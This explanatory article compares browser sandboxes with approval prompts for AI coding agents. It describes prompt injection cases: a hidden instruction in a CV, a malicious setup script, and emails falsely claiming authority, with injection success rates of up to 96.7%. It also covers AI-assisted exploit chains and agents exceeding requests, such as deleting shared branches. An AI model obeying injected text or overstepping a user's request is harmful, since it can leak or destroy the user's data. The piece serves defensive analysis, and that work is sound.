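# User-approved AI agent actions and untrusted web code: how their security compares

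## What web code and approved agent actions are

Much of the time, a personal computer is running instructions that its owner neither wrote nor read. Most of them come through the web browser, which downloads code with almost every page and runs it immediately. AI agents are a newer source of such instructions. An AI agent is a language model (software that produces text by predicting what comes next) connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, use websites or send messages. Many agents stop before a risky step and show an approval prompt, a dialog in which the user allows or refuses the action.

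A browser protects users by limiting what untrusted web code can access. An AI agent often relies instead on a person to approve or reject an action, and an approved action then usually runs without further limits. Whether human approval makes the agent safer than the browser depends on how often the person rejects the actions they should and how much an approved action can affect.

### When a browser opens an unknown page

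When someone follows a link, the browser downloads the page from the site's server and immediately runs any JavaScript (the programming language of the web) it contains, without showing a dialog. In *the browser is the sandbox*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Paul Kinlan, a developer advocate at Google, who says thirty years of work have gone into making the browser a place to run "incredibly hostile, untrusted code from anywhere on the web".

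That place is a sandbox, a technical limit on what running code can read, change or contact, enforced regardless of what the code tries to do. In Chrome, a page's code runs in a renderer, a separate process to which the operating system gives almost no access to files. When the renderer needs something from outside, the browser's main process checks the request against a fixed policy and either carries it out or refuses. The sandbox works without having to tell good pages from bad ones. *Sandbox*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, tells engineers to assume that the code inside is malicious almost as soon as it starts running.

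Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that nobody can write perfect code for a project the size of Chrome, and that a browser spends most of its time on input that may be hostile. The engineers therefore planned for an attacker taking over the part that handles the page. Firefox follows the same reasoning, and Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model* describes low-rights processes meant to keep a compromise from reaching the rest of the system.

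Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents code from one site from reading another site's content, such as an email open in another tab.

### When an agent proposes a command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example of the other arrangement when it runs in Manual mode. The user types a request, such as to get a project running. The model reads some files and proposes a command for the shell, the text interface through which a user controls programs and files. Software around the model then checks the command against its rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a built-in set of read-only commands runs immediately, while editing a file, running tests or executing most other commands brings up an approval prompt. The user can approve the action once or allow it from then on. Once the user approves, the command runs, its output goes back to the model, and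 the model proposes the next step.

A user's approval determines whether a command runs, but it usually doesn't limit what the command can do. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, written for the company's own command-line agent, warns that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files, pushing code to a shared repository and making network requests. A command run without a sandbox inherits the user's rights, meaning everything the account can read, change or contact. In Manual mode, Claude Code's file tools ask before going outside the project folder, but the user can approve that access, and an approved shell command can write anywhere the account can.

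The user's rights cover nearly everything most people care about. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that separate user accounts would act as a boundary, but in practice people do all their work under one. She finds no good way to give an agent access to the whole computer except the password manager, the bank and a few files of access keys. The browser is the software on her machine that does keep such things apart, since each site has its own cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) that other sites cannot access. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* lists what an agent running on a workstation without isolation puts at risk: passwords, source code, personal files and, through stolen credentials, the other systems the user can log in to.

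Some agents combine a prompt with a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, by default runs commands on the user's own machine in a sandbox, where they have no network access and can write only inside the project's workspace. The user gets a prompt when a command has to go beyond those limits. Approving a command in Codex therefore often lets that one command out of the sandbox, while a command approved for an unsandboxed agent runs with all of the user's access. Other products take the user out of most decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several plans would start with an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. User approval on its own is still common, and it remains the default in the main agent sessions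 of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. According to the editor's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the user sees the tool's name and inputs and chooses how far the approval extends.

### Prompt injection

An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as web pages, downloaded files, messages and the output of other programs. Prompt injection is text in this material that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview. If the model follows it, text submitted as data has worked as a command, even though the candidate never had access to the system.

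SQL injection exploits the same confusion of data and commands. An attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never mistake one for the other. David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because a model handles its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text and predicts the next piece from all of it. Developers can reduce the problem by training a model to favour its user's instructions or by labelling outside text. He still thinks the flaw may never go away entirely, and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. That advice matters for approval prompts, which are one of the few protections for a user's files when a model has been misled.

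### Separations that a maker promises to repair

A security boundary is a separation that a software maker promises to enforce and repairs as a vulnerability when it fails. Other protections help but carry no such promise. Microsoft publishes a list of the boundaries it recognises in Windows. The list includes the web browser, where a website must not be able to break the same-origin policy or tamper with the native code and data of the sandbox in Edge, Microsoft's browser. If someone demonstrates a site that can, and the flaw is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a fix. The list also includes the separation between user accounts, but a command that an agent runs for a user runs as that user, so it does not cross that boundary.

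Windows has for years had a consent dialog, User Account Control, which appears when a program tries to make system-wide changes. Microsoft classifies it as a feature that adds protection without being robust, and by default does not fix ways around it. Microsoft's older *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* explains that a weakness that bypasses the consent prompt is not a vulnerability, because the prompt is not a security boundary. User Account Control is the nearest precedent on a personal computer for an agent's approval prompt. Visual Studio Code similarly calls its rules for automatically approving an agent's terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

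These lists show which protections a maker promises to repair, not how well those protections work. A boundary covered by the promise can still break often, and a dialog that isn't covered can prevent many problems. Calling something a sandbox doesn't mean the promise covers it. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that the editor's agent sandbox is not a standalone security boundary. The promise affects what happens after a failure. When a page escapes from a browser, the maker has a bug to fix, and the fix protects everyone, but when a user approves the wrong command, the software has worked as designed and there may be nothing to patch.

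### One hostile script by two routes

Suppose an attacker writes a script that looks for private files and saved passwords and sends them to a server of his own.

In the first case, the attacker puts the script in a web page, and it starts almost as soon as a visitor opens the page. The script tries to open the visitor's documents but fails because the renderer does not have permission to read them. To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in the browser or operating system that the makers have not yet fixed or the visitor has not yet patched.

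In the second case, the attacker publishes a software project that appears useful but whose setup script steals the documents. A user downloads the project and asks an agent to get it running. The agent reads in the project's instructions that setup comes first and asks the user to approve running the script. Once approved, the script runs with the user's permissions, so it can open the documents without exploiting a flaw in any program.

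(The two scripts would differ as pieces of code, since a web page and a shell run different languages. Their purpose is the same.)

It is debatable whether the second case involves prompt injection. Running a project's setup script is a sensible interpretation of the user's request, and a careful human colleague might do the same. It would clearly be injection if the project's files contained instructions for the agent to drop the task and upload the user's documents. The setup script doesn't need such instructions, so it is harder for any reviewer to judge.

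Some tools add a check before an agent can act. Visual Studio Code opens folders that the user has not marked as trusted in a restricted mode, which also disables agents. To use an agent there, the user must first trust the folder, which allows code to run without certifying anything about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists running code copied from outside repositories among the actions that Claude Code's automated reviewer should block by default, because the agent has no basis for trusting that code.

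### Comparing the risks

Risk assessors have long taken such situations apart into likelihoods and a loss. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does so in SP 800-30, its guide to risk assessment. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains the scheme with an attack meant to knock a website offline: one estimate for how likely the attack is, another for how likely it is to succeed once it comes, and a separate evaluation of the damage. A version of this fits web code and agents alike. For one encounter with hostile content, the expected loss is

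$$R = s \times f \times L$$

where $s$ is the chance that the hostile content gets an action started, $f$ is the chance that the barrier fails once the action has started, and $L$ is the loss that follows.

For web code, $s$ is close to 1 because browsers start a page's code by design. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come from keeping $f$, the chance that the code breaks out of its confinement, low. For an agent, $s$ is the chance that it proposes the harmful action, and $f$ is the chance that the user approves it or an existing rule allows it.

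An agent may well ignore hostile text. The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several agents. Some runs had approvals switched off, so only the model itself could stop an attack, and the success rate approximates $s$ alone. Anthropic reports that in those runs attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its own latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between companies needs caution because Anthropic commissioned and paid for the test, the testers had tuned the attacks on an older Anthropic model, and they left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. The spread is still informative, but the results are of little use for estimating the risk from the setup script, which an agent might propose nearly every time because the user's request calls for it.

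An agent's judgment and a user's approval together can still stop fewer attacks than a good browser sandbox alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent proposes the harmful action in one of every 50 encounters with hostile content, and the user approves half of those proposals. One encounter in 100 then ends in a loss. A browser would do as badly only if one hostile page in 100 escaped its sandbox.

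The possible loss also differs, because page code that stays inside its sandbox cannot read the user's documents, while an approved command starts with access to them. David C suggests that designers imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. Much of that damage is permanent because, as Visual Studio Code warns, stopping the agent does not undo a finished command or retrieve data that has left the machine. This difference can disappear. An attacker who breaks out of the renderer through an operating system flaw may compromise the whole computer, and an agent inside a container can lose only what the container holds or can reach. OpenAI notes that this can include the agent's own login credentials.

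The approval rate used for $f$ in the formula should be the rate for harmful proposals, and a user's habits with ordinary commands may be a poor guide to it. $R$ describes a single encounter, but people open far more unknown pages than unknown projects, so a small risk per page can add up.

### Attacks and the agent's own mistakes

An agent can do harm without an attacker. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. Prompt injection makes the agent serve an attacker. A misaligned model would pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said at the time of writing that it did not see this in practice. Most of the examples from its internal incident log involve overeager agents. One user asked for a clean-up of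 old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent began deleting the copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

A prompt has a fair chance of catching errors like these, because nobody has disguised the action and the user knows what he meant. If the dialog shows that the command will delete branches on the server, he can see the mismatch. The same dialog is less effective against an attack, because the attacker has influenced what the user sees, and a setup script's name doesn't show what the script contains. For honest mistakes, the prompt's effectiveness is somewhere in between, because the user may share the agent's mistake, such as believing that a shared database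 is a test copy.

A reviewer's results on one kind of harm do not carry over to another. Anthropic's automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. The exact ratio between these rates means little because the first set is so small and the second is synthetic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Human users would seldom be wrong about their own consent, but they might be much worse at spotting disguised data theft.

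A sandbox enforces the same limits whether an attacker or a model's mistake caused a command. It blocks the theft of files outside the project in either case, but it doesn't stop an agent from wrecking the user's work inside the project folder, where the sandbox allows changes.

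## How browsers confine code from unknown websites

JavaScript in a web page has no function for opening a file by its path, so the hostile script from the earlier example can't even request the visitor's documents. An attacker who exploits a browser bug to get past that limit faces several more barriers.

### The renderer and the process above it

Chrome's renderers run under a single browser process, which manages the user interface, files and network traffic, as Lee, Keum and colleagues explain in *Site Isolation is Dead*. On Windows, the browser process starts each renderer with a restricted token, the credential that Windows checks whenever a program tries to open something. An attacker who has taken full control of a renderer can make it request the visitor's documents, but Windows denies the request because the token doesn't permit access.

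He can also make the renderer send requests to the browser process, which does have access to files. A component called ChildProcessSecurityPolicy helps check these requests by tracking what each renderer may request. According to The Chromium Projects' *Quarterly Updates* (2026), Chrome's engineers spent early 2026 removing cases in which a check failed because the component lacked the information it needed. They also began rewriting the component in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory-handling errors.

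V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, has its own smaller sandbox inside the renderer. V8 keeps the data it works on in an isolated region of memory, so an attacker who corrupts that data cannot immediately overwrite the rest of the process. An attacker who escapes the V8 sandbox is still inside the renderer, with no access to files.

### Keeping sites apart

Much of what an attacker wants is already in the browser, such as a bank account open in another tab. The same-origin policy protects it by preventing a page from reading or changing pages of a different origin. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, so a page served over https from bank.example has a different origin from a page on attacker.example, and from the same bank's page served over plain http. If the bank allows it, a malicious page can load the bank's page in a frame inside itself, but neither page can read or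 change the other, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) explain in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*.

The browser applies the rule in many places because pages can interact through many features. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that browsers have historically differed in the details. If the code enforcing the rule ran only in the renderer, an attacker who took over the renderer could switch it off. Site isolation therefore gives each website its own renderer process. The bank's data is then in a different process from the attacker's code, and the operating system stops processes from accessing each other's memory. Chrome turned on site isolation for nearly all desktop users in 2018, the year researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that could let code read data elsewhere in its own process.

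The separation is a little coarser than the same-origin policy. Two hosts under one registered domain, such as mail.example.com and shop.example.com, are different origins but the same site, so they may share a renderer. The Chromium Projects describe experiments with isolating every origin on computers with enough memory. On Android, Chrome still does not isolate some sites.

(Agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them, complicate all of this, because the agent may need to see several sites at once.)

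### Files, cameras and printers

Web pages sometimes need things from outside the sandbox, and browsers then ask the user. To upload a photo, a page has the browser open a file picker. The browser draws the picker, the user chooses a file, and the page receives only that file. Willison points out that a page can get read-only access to a whole folder in the same way in Firefox, Safari and Chrome. The user sets the limits of the permission by choosing the file or folder, and doesn't have to judge a description of what the page will do.

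A page needs the user's permission to access the camera, microphone or location. When a page requests the camera, for example, the browser shows a dialog naming the site and the device. If the user refuses, the page gets an error. If he agrees, the permission applies only to that origin and that device. A mistaken approval may let a stranger watch him through his camera, which is a serious harm, but it doesn't give the stranger access to his documents or his bank. $L$ in the risk formula is therefore usually small for a mistaken approval in a browser compared with a mistaken approval of an unsandboxed command.

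The same-origin policy mostly stops a page from reading another site's replies, but it doesn't stop the page from sending many kinds of request. A hostile page could therefore send commands to a visitor's router or printer, which might accept them because they come from within the home network. Since version 142, Chrome has required public websites to get the user's permission before contacting devices on the local network, and The Chromium Projects report extending the rule to more kinds of connection in 2026.

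Many sites ask to send notifications, and some abuse this permission too, using it for spam and scams. Chrome on Android now warns users when a notification looks deceptive and offers to unsubscribe them from the site. Browsers do rely on approval prompts, and users do answer them badly, but the prompts grant one capability at a time.

### What a confined page can still do

A page can steal from people without leaving its sandbox. For example, it can imitate a bank's login page and capture the password the visitor types in. The sandbox has nothing to block, since the visitor is giving his own data to the attacker's site. Chrome tries to catch deceptive pages in other ways, including a menu item for reporting unsafe sites and a small language model on the user's computer that looks for signs of fake technical support.

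Tracking is harder to prevent, because a page can learn about its visitor from features that look harmless. The Chromium Projects mention experiments to stop pages from using spelling-error highlights to discover which words a user has added to the browser's dictionary. Another change randomises the port numbers of network connections on Windows, since predictable ones could help to track the user. The local network permission is also meant to limit tracking, because the set of devices in a home can help to identify who lives there.

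The same-origin policy does not protect a site whose own page contains the attacker's code. If a shop displays customers' reviews without removing scripts, a script in a review runs as part of the shop's page. The browser gives it the same access as the shop's own code, including access to the visitor's orders and address. Sites can reduce the danger by giving the browser a list of the scripts they intend to run. A similar problem arises when a site loads code from an outside supplier that an attacker has compromised.

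None of these attacks needs a flaw in the browser, so counting only sandbox escapes will understate the harm hostile web pages do to people. However, an agent working on the web for its user can run into the same fake login pages.

### Breaking out

To reach the visitor's files, the attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Espionage groups did so in August and September 2026 with BlueMoon, an exploit kit (a ready-made set of attacks on known flaws) that the security firm Proofpoint discovered and described in *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026). According to IntelFusions' *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (2026), victims received an email with a link to a page that attacked two flaws in V8 and then one in Windows. According to ilsoftware.it's *BlueMoon* (2026), the first flaw let the attacker read and write V8's own memory. The second let him escape the V8 sandbox and run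 code of his choice in the renderer. The renderer still had hardly any rights, so he needed the Windows flaw to get past that last restriction.

Researchers at the security startup Xbow used an AI model to help build a comparable chain and reported it to Google. Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, following an account in The Register, describes the steps.

| Barrier | BlueMoon | Xbow's chain |
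|---|---|---|
| V8's handling of memory | A flaw in V8 | A flaw in V8's optimising compiler |
| The V8 sandbox | A second flaw in V8 | A flaw in decoding animated images |
| The renderer's limited rights | A flaw in Windows | A flaw in Chrome's crash reporter |

No single flaw in either chain would have given the attacker control of the computer. A serious browser flaw can therefore be less dangerous on its own than a notice about it suggests. Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026) quotes the official description of BlueMoon's first flaw, which lets an attacker run code "inside the sandbox". Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026) covers a graphics component flaw that is useful at a later step, once an attacker has compromised the renderer.

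The last barrier depends on more than the browser. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), a yearly review by Google's threat researchers, found that each browser sandbox escape discovered in 2025 targeted something in the operating system or hardware underneath, such as Windows, the Android system that runs apps, or the software for a particular graphics chip. None worked against the browser sandbox in general. Xbow's chain went through a part of Chrome instead, so browser makers' own code is also part of the problem.

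### How often attackers get through

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available) in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them and operating systems for 44%. The browser share was much larger in 2021 and 2022, and Charrier and colleagues take the fall as a sign that hardening browsers works. But they caution that attackers have also become better at hiding, so researchers may be detecting fewer of the attacks.

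International Business Times Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) reports eight exploited zero-days in Chrome in 2025 and another eight in 2026 by 9 November. Less than 10% of 90 is at most eight, so combining the two sources would leave no exploited zero-days for any other browser in 2025. The sources probably classify some flaws differently. Either way, the number is small for a program with billions of users.

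A count of flaws doesn't say how many people an attack reached, though. One flaw may serve against a dozen diplomats or a million shoppers. For web code, the chance $f$ that the barrier fails can be split roughly into three parts:

$$f \approx a \times u \times r$$

Here $a$ is the share of hostile pages that carry a working chain of exploits, $u$ is the share of visitors whose software is still vulnerable to it, and $r$ is the chance that the chain works on a vulnerable machine. In an invented example where one hostile page in 10,000 carried such a chain, half of visitors were vulnerable, and the chain worked on four in five vulnerable machines, $f$ would be 0.00004, or one escape in 25,000 visits to hostile pages.

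The value of $a$ is not public, but there are reasons to think it is low. According to ilsoftware.it, ordinary criminals used exploit kits for mass attacks in the days of Internet Explorer, Flash and Java, but building a reliable exploit chain has since become much more expensive. Many of the attackers who can afford one choose their victims. TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* (2026) lists BlueMoon's targets, which include American non-governmental organisations, mining and aerospace companies and a Vietnamese manufacturer. Charrier and colleagues attribute more of the zero-days of 2025 to commercial surveillance vendors, who sell spying tools to governments and other customers, than to traditional state espionage groups. A link sent to someone on such a list may well lead to a working exploit, even if $a$ is low on average.

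The reward Google pays for a chain roughly indicates how hard it is to build. Google paid Xbow $250,000, which Playtech describes as the top reward category for a full Chrome chain. Rewards for single flaws are far smaller and vary widely. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google paid $55,000 for a V8 flaw that attackers were already exploiting and $500 for a page-transition flaw, although it rated the two equally severe and fixed both in June. The researcher who reported BlueMoon's first flaw received $1,000. Google had changed its reward amounts in the second quarter of 2026 because its own AI tools were finding so many of the bugs that outsiders reported.

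### From a report to a patched computer

A fix for a browser flaw takes time to reach users. In the fastest recent case, a researcher reported an exploited Chrome flaw on 6 November 2026, and Google released a patch on 9 November. Clubic's *Google corrige en urgence une faille zero-day dans Chrome* warns that the update could take several days to reach everyone.

The fix for BlueMoon's first flaw took much longer to reach users. According to ilsoftware.it, the Chromium project received the report on 4 August and had the corrected code in its public repository by 7 August. The stable version of Chrome, which nearly everyone uses, got the fix on 3 September. TechRadar puts the first observed attack on 28 August. For almost four weeks, anyone could study the correction and identify the flaw, while ordinary users had no patch to install. Proofpoint thinks the kit's developer probably worked out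 the flaw from the correction.

The industry calls this delay the patch gap. Google normally withholds the details of a flaw until most users have the update. Its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), which announced the version that fixed BlueMoon's second flaw, repeats that policy. But Chrome is built on open-source code, so a skilled reader can tell from the fix where the flaw was. Fixes reach users of Edge, Brave and other Chromium-based browsers later still, because the makers of those browsers have to adopt each fix and release it themselves.

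BlueMoon's third step relied on a Windows flaw that affected only older versions, including the first release of Windows 11. In August, nearly every Chrome user was exposed to the attack on the browser, but the kit couldn't complete the third step on newer versions of Windows.

The last delay comes from the user, because Chrome downloads updates automatically but applies them only when it restarts, and people with many tabs open put that off. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) gives one to two days for sorting, fixing, testing and releasing a patch, and says that waiting for the restart can add significantly to the risk. Google's engineers are working on replacing parts of the running browser without a full restart. On a Mac, Chrome already restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

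### What AI changed in 2026

The number of known browser flaws rose sharply in 2026. Lee and colleagues found 295 published Chrome vulnerabilities for 2023 to 2025. Chrome 153, released in September 2026, alone contained 230 security fixes. Entrevue's *Chrome* reports 204 fixes in the first stable version of Chrome 158 in mid-November and another 229 in an update about two weeks later. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from a public database and the newer ones from release notes, but the gap is too large for differences in counting to explain.

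AI seems to account for most of this. In early 2026 Google's security team built a system in which its Gemini model searches the Chrome code for vulnerabilities. The system found a flaw that let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files, which the separation of processes is supposed to prevent. The flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years. Outside researchers also use AI to search for flaws. PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026) notes that a researcher at Anthropic reported ten of the 21 critical flaws in the 1 December update, although Google did not credit the company's model with all ten.

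Google argues that finding more bugs is not a sign of failure, because attackers can't use a bug once it is fixed. A flaw found after 13 years was there all along, and fixing it makes users safer. But the argument is weaker for flaws that nobody would have found without AI, since fixing them in public code may alert attackers to them before users have the patch.

Attackers can use the same tools. Xbow's researchers built their exploit chain in six days, spending about $40,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Agents based on the model searched Chrome's source code, tested hypotheses and wrote early versions of the exploits. People chose the targets, checked the conclusions and decided which flaws to combine, and a team member told reporters that the work took a good deal of human expertise. The $40,000 doesn't include the researchers' time. Still, a small company with skilled staff could do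 this work in a week, although ilsoftware.it describes it as having become very expensive, and a criminal group could hire similar people.

It is less clear whether attackers already work like this. SC Media's *Chinese state-linked hackers exploit Chrome vulnerability* says that AI may have helped to develop BlueMoon, perhaps by speeding up the work of turning a public patch into an exploit. IntelFusions treats the same evidence as suggestive but not conclusive. The number of exploited Chrome zero-days hasn't jumped either. Eight by early November is a slightly faster pace than eight in all of 2025, but the difference could be chance with numbers this small, and the count leaves out attacks that nobody detected.

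Espionage groups were using BlueMoon against Chrome users who had no patch to install a month after Google's July post declared that the advantage "remains firmly with defenders". Google, as Chrome's maker, is also not a neutral judge of who is ahead. But it is working on defenses that don't depend on finding each bug before an attacker does. It is using Rust to replace the parts of Chrome that have had the most flaws, and adding checks to the older code that make common memory errors harder to exploit. It has also begun work with Microsoft on a stronger renderer sandbox for Windows, which will take several quarters and would help even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

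The surge in bug reports has also become a burden. Chrome's security team now uses automated tools to reproduce and sort incoming bugs, and it rejects more reports that don't follow its guidelines. Chrome ships with about 1,700 components from other projects, and a fix to any of them must be added to the browser before it protects Chrome users.

### ActiveX, or asking first

Browsers once tried asking the user for approval instead. In 1996 Microsoft released Internet Explorer 3, which supported ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could include to do things like play video or open a company's documents. Controls were native code, like other Windows programs. When a page needed a control that the computer didn't have, the browser downloaded it and checked its digital signature, which showed who had published it and that nobody had altered it since. A dialog then named the publisher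 and asked whether to install the control. If the user agreed, the control ran with the user's rights.

The technologies that competed with ActiveX limited what code could do. Java applets, programs in Sun Microsystems' Java language that a page could include, ran in a sandbox that kept them away from local files and let them connect only to the server they came from. JavaScript, which Netscape introduced in 1995, had no way to open files. Microsoft had a reasonable case for ActiveX. People bought software in shops because they trusted the publisher named on the box, and a signature identified the publisher of software on the internet. ActiveX also used native code, which was faster and could do far more than an applet.

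A signature does not show what a program does. In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain published a properly signed ActiveX control that shut down the visitor's computer. Early in 1997 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed on television how a control could secretly add a bank transfer to the user's accounting software. A signature could also misidentify the publisher. In 2001 VeriSign, a company that issued signing certificates, gave two in Microsoft's name to an impostor.

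Legitimate ActiveX controls caused a longer-lasting problem. A user might have good reason to approve a control from a well-known company, but it then stayed on his computer. If its publisher had marked it as safe for web pages to use, other pages could use it too, and a hostile page could exploit a bug in it to gain the user's rights without a new approval dialog. Microsoft eventually sent out lists of controls that Internet Explorer should not load.

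People also got used to approving ActiveX controls. In South Korea, banks and public offices relied on ActiveX for their security software well into the 2010s, so anyone who refused the controls could not bank online.

Microsoft restricted ActiveX in stages. In 2004 it replaced the pop-up dialog with a bar at the top of the page that users had to click before they could install anything. Internet Explorer 7, released in 2006, disabled most of the controls already on a computer until the user allowed them. Edge, released in 2015, did not support ActiveX, although it later gained a special mode in which companies can still run old controls. Microsoft dropped ActiveX partly for security, but also because it tied websites to Windows and Internet Explorer, and because by 2015 ordinary web pages could play video and draw graphics without any added program.

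Using a sandbox rather than relying on a prompt did not guarantee security. Java applets ran in a sandbox, but in the early 2010s criminals broke out of it so often that security experts told people to remove Java from their browsers. Users had to update Java separately, and many didn't. Chrome dropped support for Java's browser plug-in in 2015 and Firefox in 2017. Browsers still run JavaScript, in engines that the browser makers write themselves and patch along with the rest of the browser.

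## How outside text becomes an action with the user's rights

The malicious setup script from the earlier example can run only if the agent reads the project's files, the model proposes running the script, the permission rules don't block it, and the user approves it when the rules require approval. A defence can stop the attack at any of these steps, or limit what the script can do once it is running.

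### From a project's files to a running command

Makers of agents filter some of what a model reads. Anthropic says that when Claude Code fetches a web page, a separate model call usually reads the page and passes on only an answer. In auto mode, another check scans the output of the agent's tools and flags suspicious content before the model sees it. By default, Codex searches OpenAI's index of web pages instead of fetching live ones, though OpenAI still tells users to distrust the results. These filters do little against the setup script, because projects routinely tell people to run one and there may be nothing suspicious to flag.

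The model may still decline to propose the command. It could open the script first, notice that it collects private files, and warn the user. That depends on the model's training and on how well the attacker has hidden the script's purpose.

Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules, so hostile text can change what the model tries to do but not what the rules allow. A rule can block a command, let it run, or require the user's approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code also requires approval for any command it can't fully analyse.

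The user then sees the command with a short description and approves or refuses it. If he refuses with a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues. If he refuses without one, Claude Code normally stops and waits for him. Many users no longer see these prompts, because Anthropic has made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan. In auto mode, the automated reviewer decides instead of the user. Prompts return if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total.

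Once the command is running, only a sandbox or the limits of the user's account can restrict it. Its output goes back to the model, so even a harmless command can bring in hostile text that influences what the model proposes next.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

David C attributes the problem to a model handling its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt that marking the two apart would solve it, because much of what an agent reads is supposed to direct it. For example, a project's setup guide is outside text, but it is also a list of instructions the user wants the agent to follow.

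Some attacks contain no instruction. Suppose someone emails a request for a travel refund and writes that the head of department has approved it. A filter that looks for commands hidden in data will find none. The right response depends on whether the head of department really approved the refund, and the agent can't determine that from the email.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested existing defences on 4,200 pairs of emails to an AI assistant. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version was a claim that the assistant had authority to act. Two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The test was slightly unfair to the detectors because they received only the email, while the right answer depended on what the user had authorised, and because Meta had trained them to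 catch cruder wording.

The results for training are more worrying. In one set of runs, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. On a separate set of 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent anything, so the training hadn't made SecAlign more likely to act on injections in general. But SecAlign reported only 54.6% of those injections to the user, while the original model reported 89.8%.

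These results cover only two models, neither of which Anthropic or OpenAI uses in its coding agents. Still, Llama's rates for the two kinds of email are so close that false authority can't have been the main problem. The model seems to have had trouble identifying what the user's request covered.

A clearly stated limit can help with that. In another of their experiments, an assistant received an authorised request and an unauthorised one in the same email thread. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that messages to outsiders needed his approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. But the experiment did not include an attacker, and a determined one would have a reason to try to persuade the assistant to ignore the limit.

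### How often injection succeeds

Published success rates for prompt injection range from under 1% to over 95%, mostly because testers set up the attack differently. Anthropic-funded results from Trajectory Labs (2026) are at the low end. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian got both a very low and a very high rate from the same model. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2026), Korgul, Yang and colleagues tested agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn.

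| Test | Target | Attempts | Did the attack adapt to the target? | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Anthropic's latest models | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | No, testers tuned it on an older Anthropic model | Approvals off | 0.09% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | No | Approvals off | 19.03% |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, ordinary emails | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 150 scenarios | No | No approval step | 0.67% |
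| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, tailored emails | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 150 scenarios, up to 45 emails each | Yes | No approval step | 96.7% |
| Korgul and colleagues | Six models from 2025 | 630 per model | No, fixed templates | No approval step | 13% to 43% |

In the test with tailored emails, the attacker was a language model with access to the assistant's standing instructions. It made three separate series of attempts, each with up to 15 emails, and got feedback after each failure. An attempt counted as successful if the assistant sent an email when the user had asked only for a summary. Most of the successful emails contained made-up evidence that the user had already agreed.

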